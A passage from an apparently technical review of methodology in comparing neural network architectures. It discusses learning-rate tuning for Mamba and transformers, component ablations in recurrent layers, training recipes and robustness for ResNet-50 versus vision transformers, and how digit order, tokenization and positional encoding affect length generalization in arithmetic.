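Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, tested whether poor tuning had exaggerated the limit. They did over 3,000 runs on this task and a copying task, using about 20,000 GPU hours. For associative recall, they tested six main architectures with one or two layers and widths from 64 to 2,048. The sequences ranged from 64 tokens with four pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Each network trained for 50 passes through 100,000 examples. For each combination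 of architecture, size and sequence length, they searched for the best learning rate and reported results over three seeds.

Two-layer attention networks worked across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena, another alternative to attention, scored near zero at most learning rates but almost perfectly within a narrow range. The learning rates Arora and colleagues tried could miss that range. With a finer search, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width.

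A coarse search can miss a narrow window of usable learning rates. Suppose each learning rate tried is ten times the last, and the network works only within a window whose upper end is twice its lower end. If the window is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it contains one of the rates tried is log 2 / log 10, or about 30%. The same search would always succeed for an architecture that works across a tenfold range.

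The evidence against the earlier conclusion is strongest for Mamba, which Arora and colleagues did not include in their original paper, though they described some experiments with it in a blog post. For narrow Hyena networks, a considerable gap remained after tuning, and one-layer Hyena networks still needed a width greater than the sequence length.

Mamba's window was also narrow when the task was to copy a string of tokens, as the transformer again worked across a wide range. The copying experiments also showed that matching two architectures by their number of weights can mislead:

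| Architecture | Layers | Width | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Depth and width are part of the tuning, because a size that suits one architecture may handicap another. Mamba could hardly copy at all when it was enlarged to the transformer's size by adding layers, but it copied perfectly when it was made wider instead, with the same number of weights. Testing only the deeper model would have wrongly suggested that Mamba can hardly copy. On associative recall, one-layer attention networks failed at every width while one-layer Mamba succeeded, although adding a short convolution let attention succeed too.

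Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how they train rather than in what they can represent. Their results support this for Mamba on these two tasks, but Hyena's remaining gap suggests that capacity also matters. Not all recurrent designs have this narrow window. DeltaNet, which updates its state by a different rule, was about as stable as a transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that Mamba's state fades at each step, which weakens the training signal from distant tokens, and that DeltaNet avoids this, but they did not test that explanation directly.

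Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) later found less sensitivity to learning rate. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, they trained networks that combine attention and Mamba layers in different orders. Because of Okpekpe and Orvieto's result, they checked how learning rate affected eight-layer networks on a version of associative recall with two-token keys. In their code, networks made only of Mamba layers showed "remarkable resilience" to learning rate, but some hybrids consisting mostly of Mamba layers performed best only within a very narrow band of learning rates. The ranking of the architectures stayed mostly the same for learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.001.

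The two studies differ in network size, task details, code and training length, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Depth alone probably doesn't, since Okpekpe and Orvieto also found a narrow window of workable learning rates for deeper Mamba networks on copying. The pure Mamba networks may also have looked stable partly because their best performance on this task was lower than the hybrids', so a bad learning rate could reduce it by less. Sensitivity measured in one codebase on one task shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the architecture.

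Cooper and colleagues also tuned the learning rate differently for different tasks. On two tasks, they tried nine rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, each about a third larger than the last, and chose the one with the lowest loss after one pass through the data. On another, they tried four between 0.001 and 0.1, each nearly five times the last, and trained all five seeds fully at each. The first method is less likely to miss a narrow band of good rates within its range, but it favours rates that reduce the loss quickly, which may not be the best after full training. The second avoids that problem but could miss a narrow band.

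### What counts as fair tuning

The simplest definition of fairness is an equal number of trials for each architecture. This controls the researcher's effort but still favours architectures that work with many settings, as the example of A and B showed. The result also depends on the ranges searched. Dodge and colleagues point out that years of experience may have narrowed the ranges people use for popular models, so a new architecture can start at a disadvantage even with the same number of trials. They doubt that any simple method can make such a comparison fair.

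A second definition gives each architecture the same amount of computation, which can mean very different numbers of trials. In the sentiment experiment, the network took 39 seconds to train and logistic regression took 1.56, so one trial of the network took as long as 25 of logistic regression, even though the network ran on faster hardware. If each run of A took one sixth as long as a run of B, ten trials of B would take as long as 60 of A, and A's chance of success would rise from 0.40 to 0.95. As with training length, matching computation suits practical choices between architectures better than questions about inductive bias.

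The third approach is to tune each architecture until further trials no longer improve its score. Melis and colleagues came closest to this, running their tuner until it appeared to converge. This is the best of the three approaches for measuring what an architecture can do, because the result no longer depends on the number of trials. However, it takes a lot of compute, and when good settings are rare, a lack of improvement is weak evidence that tuning is complete. If 5% of settings work, the first 30 random trials will all fail about 21% of the time.

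A comparison with unequal tuning budgets is still informative if the architecture with less tuning wins, because giving it more trials would not change the ranking. If the other architecture wins, its advantage could come from the architecture, the extra tuning or both.

Researchers studying inductive bias must also decide which score to use for tuning. On an ambiguous training set, in-distribution accuracy can't distinguish settings that lead to different rules. An out-of-distribution score can, but choosing the setting that maximizes it doesn't measure how readily the architecture learns a rule. If one setting in a hundred leads a network to the hierarchical rule, a researcher who reports only that setting has shown that the architecture can learn the rule, not that it tends to.

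To measure preference, a researcher can use in-distribution accuracy to exclude settings under which the model fails to learn the task, then report the out-of-distribution results for all the rest. The average matters more here than the maximum. If the score is the share of runs that learn a rule, the formula for the expected best result gives the average success rate over settings when n = 1, and increasingly reflects the most favourable setting as n grows.

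### Whether difficulty of tuning is part of the bias

One might object that needing careful tuning is part of an architecture's inductive bias. An architecture that finds a rule only within a narrow range of learning rates has a weaker tendency to find it than one that succeeds at almost any learning rate. Tuning until both succeed would remove a real difference between them.

The objection holds for claims that an architecture favours a rule across reasonable training recipes, because those claims are about an average that includes the settings that fail. It doesn't apply to claims about what an architecture can learn, since one working hyperparameter setting is enough to refute a claim that it can't. It also doesn't apply to a claim about an architecture under one stated recipe, as long as nobody extends that claim to other recipes.

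Even when the objection applies, failing to train is different from preferring another rule. The overall success rate for a rule X, with settings drawn from a stated range, is

P(learns X) = P(fits the training data) × P(learns X, given that it fits).

The second factor is closer to what researchers usually mean by a preference, and it can reverse the ranking. In this invented example, each network that fits the data learns either the hierarchical rule or the linear rule:

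| Architecture | Fits the data | Learns the hierarchical rule, given that it fits | Learns the hierarchical rule overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |

B learns the hierarchical rule six times as often as A, but only because it is much easier to train. Whenever A fits the data, it learns that rule. Reporting both factors shows readers that A is hard to tune but strongly biased toward the hierarchical rule, which they couldn't tell from the overall rate. Okpekpe and Orvieto's results concern the first factor, since a network that fails at associative recall usually hasn't learned some other rule that fits the training data.

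The first factor also depends on the researcher's choices. Suppose an architecture works across a tenfold range of learning rates. If the researcher samples evenly on a logarithmic scale from a hundredfold range that includes it, half the settings work. With a 10,000-fold range, only a quarter do. Researchers who count difficulty of tuning as part of the bias therefore need to state and justify the ranges they searched. Melis and colleagues recommend that publications routinely identify models that perform well only within narrow ranges, which would let readers judge this difficulty.

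## Comparisons that change more than the architecture

Even when researchers tune two architectures equally well, they may be comparing more than they intend. An architecture's name usually refers to a combination of several components, and published networks also come with their own training recipes and sometimes pretrained weights. If a comparison changes all of these at once, it can't show which one caused a difference in performance.

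### The components of a recurrent layer

A Mamba-2 layer combines a rule for updating its state, a gate that depends on the input, and a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it. Researchers have often compared Mamba with recurrent designs that lack the convolution, so a difference in recall could come from the convolution alone. Boesch and Wee (2026) switched such components on and off one at a time in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a small-scale preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

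The networks had one layer, about 29,000 weights and a state of 1,024 numbers. The hardest task was recalling the values in 32 key-value pairs. A network that stored the values but not which key each belonged to would score about 0.07.

Besides the convolution, they varied decay, which shrinks the whole state at each step, and the transition, which determines how the state changes when new information arrives. In the "delta rule" transition, a network stores value v under key k by changing its state matrix S as follows:

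S_new = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ.

The network looks up a key k by multiplying the state S by it. If k has length one and β = 1, then S_new k = v, so the new value replaces whatever the state held under that key. Without the subtracted term, the result would be Sk + v, the sum of the old and new values. A diagonal transition, such as Mamba-2's, can only shrink each column of the state by some factor, so it can't erase one key's value in this way.

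The table shows the effect of the convolution on recall of 32 pairs.

| Type of layer | Learning rate | Without convolution | With convolution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule with decay | Same for both | 0.518 | 0.983 | 0.47 |
| Delta rule with decay | Tuned for both | 0.870 | 0.999 | 0.13 |
| Diagonal (Mamba-2) | Same for both | 0.151 | 0.592 | 0.44 |
| Diagonal (Mamba-2) | Tuned only without convolution | 0.172 | 0.592 | 0.42 |

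In the delta-rule layer, most of the convolution's apparent benefit disappeared with tuning, because the version without it needed a higher learning rate than the one the two versions had shared. An effect size therefore means little unless the researcher says how each version was tuned. Here, the estimated effect of adding a convolution and changing nothing else is 0.47, while the estimated difference between the best versions of the two designs is 0.13.

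Even the gap of 0.13 is provisional. The best learning rate for the version without a convolution was the highest of the three that Boesch and Wee tried, so a wider search might close more of the gap. But the version with a convolution was almost perfect, so a harder task might widen it.

For the diagonal layer, 0.42 is more likely too low than too high, since tuning the version with the convolution could only raise its best score. But Boesch and Wee used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which trains poorly. The official one scored 0.867 at the shared learning rate and 0.955 after tuning. They also cite Okpekpe and Orvieto as showing that tuning can recover much of Mamba's recall without the convolution, but it did not do so here.

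Components can also partly substitute for one another. In a third type of layer, based on a design called RWKV-7, Boesch and Wee switched both the convolution and a term similar to the delta rule's subtraction, all at the shared learning rate:

| | Without convolution | With convolution | Gain from convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without subtraction | 0.390 | 0.958 | 0.568 |
| With subtraction | 0.653 | 0.992 | 0.339 |
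| Gain from subtraction | 0.263 | 0.034 | |

Adding both components raises recall by 0.602. If we add the convolution first, it raises recall by 0.568 and the subtraction then adds only 0.034. In the reverse order, the subtraction adds 0.263 and the convolution adds 0.339. A study that removes a component from a complete network can therefore find a different effect from one that adds it to a bare network, even if both are correct.

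The table also shows how comparing whole architectures can mislead. A diagonal layer with a convolution scored 0.958, and a layer with subtraction but no convolution scored 0.653. Someone who tested only these two might conclude that diagonal transitions are better for recall, even though subtraction helped whenever the convolution was held fixed.

Decay had no measurable effect. It appeared to reduce recall by 0.32 in the first three seeds, but over 20 seeds average recall was 0.518 with decay and 0.561 without (p = 0.86). The preprint's discussion still gives the reduction as 0.32. All these effects depend on a small state. When Boesch and Wee made the layers four times as wide, every version solved every recall task.

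### Differences among transformers

Transformers can also have different inductive biases from one another. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (Kang, Thukral and Kim, 2026) changed only the function that turns attention scores into weights. The usual function, softmax, makes the weights on all tokens sum to one, so raising one token's score lowers the weights on the others. The alternative, sigmoid, sets each weight independently. Because this change adds no parameters, the networks could start from identical initial weights and see the same examples in the same order.

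The networks had 124 million weights, and each version had five seeds. On web text similar to the training data, average perplexity was 21.3 with softmax and 21.8 with sigmoid. On scientific papers from arXiv, it was 105.0 with softmax and 76.9 with sigmoid, but on tweets it was 133.7 with softmax and 152.9 with sigmoid. The choice hardly mattered in distribution but made a large difference on other text, and the better version depended on the kind of text. All the networks used the same hyperparameters, so tuning each version separately might change these gaps.

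Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced a transformer's softmax and activation functions with adjustable curves and fitted the curves to one task. They then froze the curves and trained new networks with them from scratch. On addition and nested arithmetic, the new networks learned two to three times as fast as tuned standard transformers. On some tasks, the standard transformers' results varied widely between seeds, while the new networks' results did not.

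Most of these benefits did not carry over to other tasks, where many of the modified networks did worse than a standard transformer. The comparison also somewhat favours the modified networks, because their curves already contained information about the task. But it shows that seed variance can depend on small components.

### Training recipes for image networks

Differences in training recipes complicated comparisons between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Many papers compared newer architectures with results from older recipes for ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) kept the architecture unchanged and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 80.4% by using 600 passes through the data, a different optimizer and loss, and stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images, such as blending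 two together).

DeiT-S, a vision transformer about the size of ResNet-50, had a published accuracy of 79.8%, 3.7 points above the older ResNet-50 result. That lead is weak evidence about architecture because the training recipes also differed. For a fairer comparison, Wightman and colleagues developed the best recipe they could for each network, limited both recipes to 300 passes through the training data, and trained each network with both.

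| Network | ImageNet, ResNet recipe | ImageNet, DeiT recipe | New test images, ResNet recipe | New test images, DeiT recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% | 68.1% | 69.2% |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S when both use ResNet-50's recipe and loses when both use DeiT-S's. Wightman and colleagues take this as evidence that a shared recipe isn't neutral. However, ResNet-50's win is uncertain, because it averaged 79.72% over 100 other seeds with its own recipe, which would put it only about 0.1 points ahead of the single DeiT-S run. The table does clearly show that the choice of recipe can change the gap from almost nothing to more than a point. When each network uses its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by half a point.

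### Robustness once recipes match

Early studies also reported that vision transformers cope much better than convolutional networks with altered or unusual images. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies compared transformers of about 86 million weights with convolutional networks of about 25 million, and that the training data, duration and augmentation also differed. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for 100 passes each, and both reached about 77% accuracy on ordinary images.

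The first test measured adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. After training on such images, the transformer DeiT-S got 40.3% right under a strong attack and ResNet-50 got 32.3%. Giving ResNet-50 the transformer's activation function raised its score to 40.3%. Under another attack, which pastes small patches onto an image, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another, raised its score to 49.1%. So the first gap came from the activation function and the second from the training recipe, and closing them did not require adding attention to ResNet-50.

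Unusual images gave a different result. The middle column below shows ResNet-50 with the recipe that made it most robust.

| Test | ResNet-50, usual recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A), accuracy | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| Corrupted images, error score (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Images with altered texture, accuracy | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

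Bai and colleagues conclude that attention-like architecture is the key to this kind of robustness and that the recipe has only subtle effects. Their results don't support the second claim, because the better recipe closed about a third of the gap on natural photographs and over half on the other two tests, though a substantial gap remained.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) objected in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* that the shared schedule had reduced DeiT-S's performance by shortening its training and removing some of its usual techniques. They also objected that ResNet-50 was no longer a good representative of convolutional networks. They instead compared published networks, each trained with its own recipe. These included ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional family that adopts many design choices from transformers but not attention.

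| Network | Type | Weights | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 88 million | 85.5% | 52.6% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 million | 84.7% | 49.7% | 45.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 million | 78.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The two transformers differ from each other far more than Swin-B differs from ConvNeXt-B. At the next larger size, Swin did slightly better than ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A and slightly worse on sketches. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner across their tests.

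ConvNeXt's results show that a network can reach this level of robustness without attention, but they don't rule out an effect of attention, since the networks differ in many other ways. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) also disputes the credit Bai and colleagues gave to attention, and identifies several other features of transformer design that improve robustness.

The way researchers prepare test images can change a network's score. One of the older convolutional networks that Pinto and colleagues tested scored 11.0% on ImageNet-A with their main preprocessing method and 26.9% with another.

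More recent comparisons still tend to favour vision transformers, but they don't settle how much of the advantage would remain if the training recipes were matched. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP networks pretrained on the same data. The transformers were more robust than the ResNets, but were also more accurate on ordinary images. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that transformers rely on more robust features, but also that the best convolutional networks can perform comparably. The experiment by Bai and colleagues still seems the closest to a recipe-matched test, although its convolutional network is now more than a decade old.

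Another approach is to compare checkpoints with equal in-distribution accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) does this for vision transformers trained by fine-tuning and by distillation (learning to imitate another network). At 82.5% accuracy, three distilled networks that differed only in their seed had robustness scores between 43.7% and 48.0%. At about 88%, near the end of training, the two methods' scores differed by at most half a point for every seed. Matching accuracy at a single early checkpoint could therefore have produced a difference mostly due to chance.

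### Initial weights

Initial weights can also change how architectures compare. In the meta-learning experiments mentioned earlier, Bencomo and colleagues trained 430 networks of four types: convolutional networks, LSTMs, transformers and multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. For each network, they searched for initial weights θ and step sizes α that would let it learn a new task in a single step:

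θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ).

Here ∇L_train(θ) is the gradient of the loss on the task's training examples, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight has its own step size. Meta-training adjusts θ and α to reduce the average loss of the updated weights θ′ on other examples from the same tasks.

In the concept-learning task, a network sees some of 16 objects, each labelled according to a hidden rule about features such as colour and shape. Bencomo and colleagues presented the objects as images or as strings of bits, which gave seven combinations of architecture and input format. The table shows the lowest and highest average accuracy among these combinations for five labelled objects, as given earlier, and for 10 and 15.

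| Labelled objects | Random weights, 200 steps | Gap | Meta-learned weights, 1 step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5–73.4% | 9.9 points | 82.3–85.8% | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 77.5–85.9% | 8.4 points | 93.5–94.7% | 1.2 points |
| 15 | 85.9–90.8% | 4.9 points | 95.5–96.5% | 1.0 point |

The scores move closer together partly because they all approach 100%. With 15 labelled objects, the worst combination made about 1.5 times as many errors as the best when training started from random weights, and still made about 1.3 times as many after meta-training. Meta-training also tuned the step sizes, while the networks that started from random weights all used the same learning rate, so better tuning may explain some of the improvement.

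Meta-training left larger differences between the architectures on a harder task, recognizing handwritten characters from five examples each. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 11.9% to 89.6%, above the 73.6% of a convolutional network with random initial weights. The meta-trained convolutional network reached 94.9%, but the LSTM reached 26.0%. Architecture mattered more when the new task differed from those in meta-training. When meta-training used only ancient alphabets, accuracy on new ones fell to 55.4% for the transformer and 89.8% for the convolutional network.

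Meta-learned weights can also impose the wrong bias. In a task based on remainders after division, Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks with divisors up to 20 and tested them with divisors from 21 to 40. Every architecture failed badly. With 20 examples encoded as bits, the meta-trained LSTM had about twice the error of an LSTM trained for ten steps from random weights.

These experiments show that different architectures can acquire similar biases through their initial weights, but architecture may still matter when training starts from random weights, which is the usual case.

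Pretraining has a similar effect on the grammar tasks. In *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022), Mueller and colleagues found that pretrained sequence-to-sequence transformers used the hierarchical rule to form questions, while networks trained only on the question task did not. Comparing a pretrained transformer with an LSTM trained from scratch would therefore be a misleading test of architecture.

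### What matching cannot achieve

Researchers often can't equalize everything except the architecture, because some training recipes work for only one of the two networks. When Bai and colleagues trained on adversarial images, ResNet-50's training collapsed with DeiT-S's optimizer, and DeiT-S's robustness fell from 40.3% to 31.9% with ResNet-50's recipe.

Measures of size also disagree. Wightman and colleagues give these figures for three networks with similar numbers of weights:

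| Network | Weights | Operations per image | Images per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 4.1 billion | 2,537 | 1,155 MB |
| ViT-S (same design as DeiT-S) | 22.0 million | 4.6 billion | 1,762 | 682 MB |
| EfficientNet-B4 (convolutional) | 19.0 million | 4.2 billion | 561 | 5,058 MB |

EfficientNet-B4 does about as many operations per image as ResNet-50 but takes more than four times as long and uses over four times the memory, partly because it processes larger images in more detail. Two versions of one architecture can also differ in how much computation they need. Pinto and colleagues note that ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have a little over 300 million weights but need about 15 and 61 billion operations per image. ViT-L/16 divides each image into patches half as wide, so it has four times as many to process.

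State size is harder still to match between recurrent networks and transformers. The layers that Boesch and Wee tested store 1,024 numbers regardless of input length. An attention layer of the same width, 32, stores a key and a value for every token, or 64 numbers per token. It reaches 1,024 numbers after 16 tokens and 4,096 after the 64 tokens that make up 32 pairs. Reducing its width to eight would bring the total at 64 tokens down to 1,024, but would also remove most of the layer's weights.

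Even matching the number of layers can make a comparison unfair. One-layer attention networks failed at associative recall in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, because attention needs one layer to link each value to its key and another to look up the value. Boesch and Wee therefore left attention out of their one-layer comparison.

Researchers can still match one quantity at a time and check whether the result holds. When Bai and colleagues extended training to 300 passes, the transformer DeiT-S scored 19.2% on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50, which has a similar number of weights, scored 8.8%. ResNet-101, which has twice as many weights but about the same ordinary accuracy as DeiT-S, scored 17.6%. Matching accuracy instead of size therefore reduced the transformer's lead from 10.4 points to 1.6.

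## Tokenization, digit format and positional encoding in length generalization

Two networks can also receive the same information in different forms. This matters most in tests of length generalization, which means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. A network that adds 40-digit numbers perfectly may fail on 50-digit ones because of the order of the digits, how the tokenizer splits numbers, or how the network receives each token's position. The failure alone therefore doesn't show that its architecture can't learn addition.

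### Digit order

Most language models write an answer one token at a time, from left to right. People add from right to left because each column may carry a one into the next. The table shows the information a network needs to write each digit of the answer in 358 + 467 = 825.

| Format | First digit written | Second digit | Third digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 358 + 467 = 825 | 8, which depends on all six input digits | 2, which depends on 5, 6, 8 and 7 | 5, which depends on 8 and 7 |
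| Reversed, 853 + 764 = 528 | 5, which depends on 8 and 7 | 2, from 5 + 6 and the last carry | 8, from 3 + 4 and the last carry |

When a network writes the sum of two numbers in normal order, the first digit is the hardest, and it can depend on more digits as the numbers get longer. For example, 499 + 500 is 999 but 499 + 501 is 1000, so changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. In reversed order, each step needs only the two digits in its column and the carry from the previous column, however long the numbers are. The network can work out that carry from the previous column's input and output digits, because a column carries exactly when its output digit is smaller than the sum of its two input digits. In 499 + 501, the last digits sum to 10 and the output digit is 0, so the column carries.

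In 2023, Lee and colleagues reversed the order of the digits so that small transformers would learn addition faster. Reversal alone did not help with numbers longer than those in training. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) compares published results and lists no length generalization for that work.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the two digit orders in networks that also had other aids to length generalization. Reversed order did better with all four positional encodings they tried. The best encoding with normal order only matched one of the weaker encodings with reversed order. A comparison of just those two networks would have missed the difference between the encodings, because the networks also differed in digit order.

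### Where the tokenizer cuts a number

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the network receives it. Some tokenizers keep every digit separate, while others group up to three digits. The table shows how the numbers in 1,234,567 + 89,012 = 1,323,579 split into tokens of up to three digits when grouped from the left and from the right.

| Grouping | 1234567 | 89012 | 1323579 |
|---|---|---|---|
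| From the left | 123 456 7 | 890 12 | 132 357 9 |
| From the right | 1 234 567 | 89 012 | 1 323 579 |

When 1,234,567 and 89,012 are split into groups of three digits starting from the right, the tokens line up by place value. The network can add 567 and 012 to get 579, then 234 and 89 to get 323, and the 1 is left over. When the groups start from the left, the numbers become 123, 456, 7 and 890, 12. The last token of the first number then holds only units, while the last token of the second holds tens and units. Similarly, 123 begins at the millions and 890 at the ten-thousands. Each token's place value depends on the length of the whole number, so the network must determine that length first.

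When numbers are split into three-digit tokens from the left, two numbers of equal length line up, but their sum may have an extra digit, which shifts every token boundary. In 9,234,567 + 1,234,567 = 10,469,134, the first tokens of the two numbers being added are 923 and 123, which add to 1,046. The answer splits into 104, 691 and 34, so its first token holds only part of that sum.

In 2024, Singh and Strouse tested the effect of digit grouping on addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizers group digits from the left. Inserting commas into the numbers forced the tokenizers to group from the right, and the models became much more accurate. The weights were the same in both conditions, so many of the original errors came from the format. The accuracy gap was smaller in larger models.

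Nogueira and colleagues found an even larger effect in 2021. A pretrained transformer failed to learn five-digit addition when its tokenizer split the numbers into irregular pieces. When they added a token for each digit's place value, it learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits, although it did not generalize beyond the lengths in its training data. A difference between two language models' arithmetic performance can therefore be due to their tokenizers.

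### How a transformer receives positions

Even with reversed order and one token per digit, a network must find the right two digits to add. Matching digits are four tokens apart in "853+764=", and n + 1 tokens apart for any two n-digit numbers. A network trained on numbers of up to 40 digits has never had to match digits 101 tokens apart, as 100-digit addition requires. Whether it can do so depends partly on its positional encoding, the method of representing each token's position in a transformer.

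| Encoding | What the network receives | What is new on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | A list of numbers for each position, combined with the token | Lists for later positions |
| Relative | A change to attention that depends on the distance between two tokens | Larger distances |
| Rotary (RoPE) | Internal representations rotated by an angle that grows with position, so that attention depends on distance | Larger distances |
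| Randomized | Positions in the right order but with random gaps, drawn from a long range | More positions at once, but none outside the training range |
| None | No explicit position | Only the greater length |

As *Position Coupling* (2024) explains, absolute encodings usually number the tokens consecutively and give each position its own vector. If these vectors are learned, those for positions that never occur in training keep their random initial values. Relative encodings avoid this problem. ALiBi, for example, lowers the attention score between two tokens by a fixed amount for each step between them. But distances beyond the training range can still produce scores unlike any in training.

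FIRE, another relative encoding, rescales distance. For a token at position i, it adjusts the attention score of a token d places earlier by

f( log(cd + 1) / log(c × max(L, i) + 1) ),

where f is a small network and training sets f, c and L. Because d can't exceed i, the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is.

A transformer with no positional encoding can't detect order if every token attends to the whole input. But in most language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which provides some information about position even without an encoding. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) cites a proof that such a network can compute 1/t at position t. This signal is weak late in a long text, since 1/100 and 1/101 differ by only about 0.0001.

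### Randomized positions

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, tested whether unfamiliar positions cause transformers to fail on longer inputs. At each training step, they drew one distinct position per token from 1 to 2,048 and sorted them. A five-token input might get positions 12, 340, 771, 1,502 and 1,990. The networks trained on inputs of up to 40 tokens and were tested on inputs of 41 to 500.

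They applied this to five encodings on 15 tasks, with ten seeds and three learning rates for each. The table gives results for one relative encoding on tasks where guessing scores 50%. The means are over ten seeds at the best learning rate.

| Task | Standard, best run | Standard, mean | Randomized, best run | Randomized, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the missing symbol in a doubled string | 54.0% | 51.1% | 100.0% | 91.4% |
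| Reverse a string | 58.3% | 54.2% | 95.1% | 77.1% |
| Duplicate a string | 51.7% | 51.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Add two binary numbers | 54.3% | 51.7% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Decide whether the number of b's is even | 51.8% | 50.4% | 52.2% | 51.4% |

On average across the 15 tasks, the best randomized encoding beat the best standard one by 12 points. The randomized encodings had fewer runs per task (150, compared with 180 for the standard ones), so extra runs can't explain the difference. Sorting the positions was essential. When Ruoss and colleagues left them unsorted, one randomized encoding's best score on string reversal fell from 75.6% to 52.8%.

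Randomizing helped some encodings far more than others. On the missing-symbol task, randomized absolute positions scored only 52.5% in the best run, while the relative encoding scored 100%. The network therefore needs both familiar positions and an encoding that suits the task.

In 2024, McLeish and colleagues extended the idea by giving each digit an encoding of its place within its own number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their best networks got up to 99% of 100-digit additions right. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026), Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo also extended it, drawing positions from a continuous range instead of a list of whole numbers. This improved length generalization too, and they could combine it with absolute, rotary and ALiBi encodings.

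### Why studies disagree about the best encoding

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, compared four encodings with none at all on reasoning and mathematical tasks. The networks without an encoding generalized best to longer inputs. Other researchers have reached different rankings:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
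| Reasoning and mathematics, standard positions (Kazemnejad and colleagues) | No encoding beats absolute, rotary, ALiBi and another relative encoding |
| Algorithmic tasks, with every position present in training (*A Formal Framework*) | Absolute beats none |
| Reversed addition with extra labels on the digits (Zhou and colleagues) | FIRE beats none |
| Addition and other tasks trained alongside longer, related tasks (*Extrapolation by Association*) | Rotary beats none |

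*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* traces the first disagreement to the positions used in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained the absolute encodings only on early positions, so the later ones were new at test time. When training included all positions, networks without an encoding did worse and failed several tasks despite an extensive hyperparameter search. The original ranking therefore reflects how absolute encodings perform at positions absent from training.

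Leaving out positional encoding doesn't fully solve the problem in larger models either. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) compares a 1.1-billion-parameter language model without positional encoding to a similar one using RoPE. They performed about equally well up to their training length of 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the model without positional encoding made smaller errors but still eventually failed.

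### Adding 100-digit numbers

Zhou and colleagues combined FIRE with randomized positions, reversed digits and index hints, which are labels that mark digits with the same place value. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, so the network can match digits by their shared letter. The hints in each training example were consecutive symbols from a fixed list of 102. Every symbol could therefore appear in training even though no number had more than 40 digits, much as randomized positions expose a network to late positions on short inputs.

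They trained transformers with 25 million weights on 30 million additions for 50,000 steps. The best of ten runs got over 98% of 100-digit additions completely right. That is 2.5 times the training length, while the best earlier result they list reached 1.5 times. With three other options for positional encoding (RoPE, no encoding, and KerpleLog, a relative encoding), even the best of ten runs became visibly less accurate beyond 60 digits.

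Without index hints, every positional encoding failed on longer numbers. On 11-digit problems, networks trained on up to 10 digits often summed the neighbors of the correct digits. In the full system, errors were about equally common with and without a carry. Finding the right digits therefore seems harder for these networks than adding them. The hints provide much of the alignment, so the 98% result doesn't show that a transformer can align long numbers written in the ordinary way.

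The effect of each aid also depended on the positional encoding. Randomized positions greatly improved FIRE but made KerpleLog much worse. Inserting random spaces between digits helped RoPE and KerpleLog slightly but harmed FIRE and networks without a positional encoding. Using the same format for every encoding can therefore put some at a disadvantage, just as a shared learning rate can for architectures. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues chose these settings separately for each encoding.

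The length of the training numbers mattered too:

| Longest training numbers | Training examples | Longest numbers with good generalization | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
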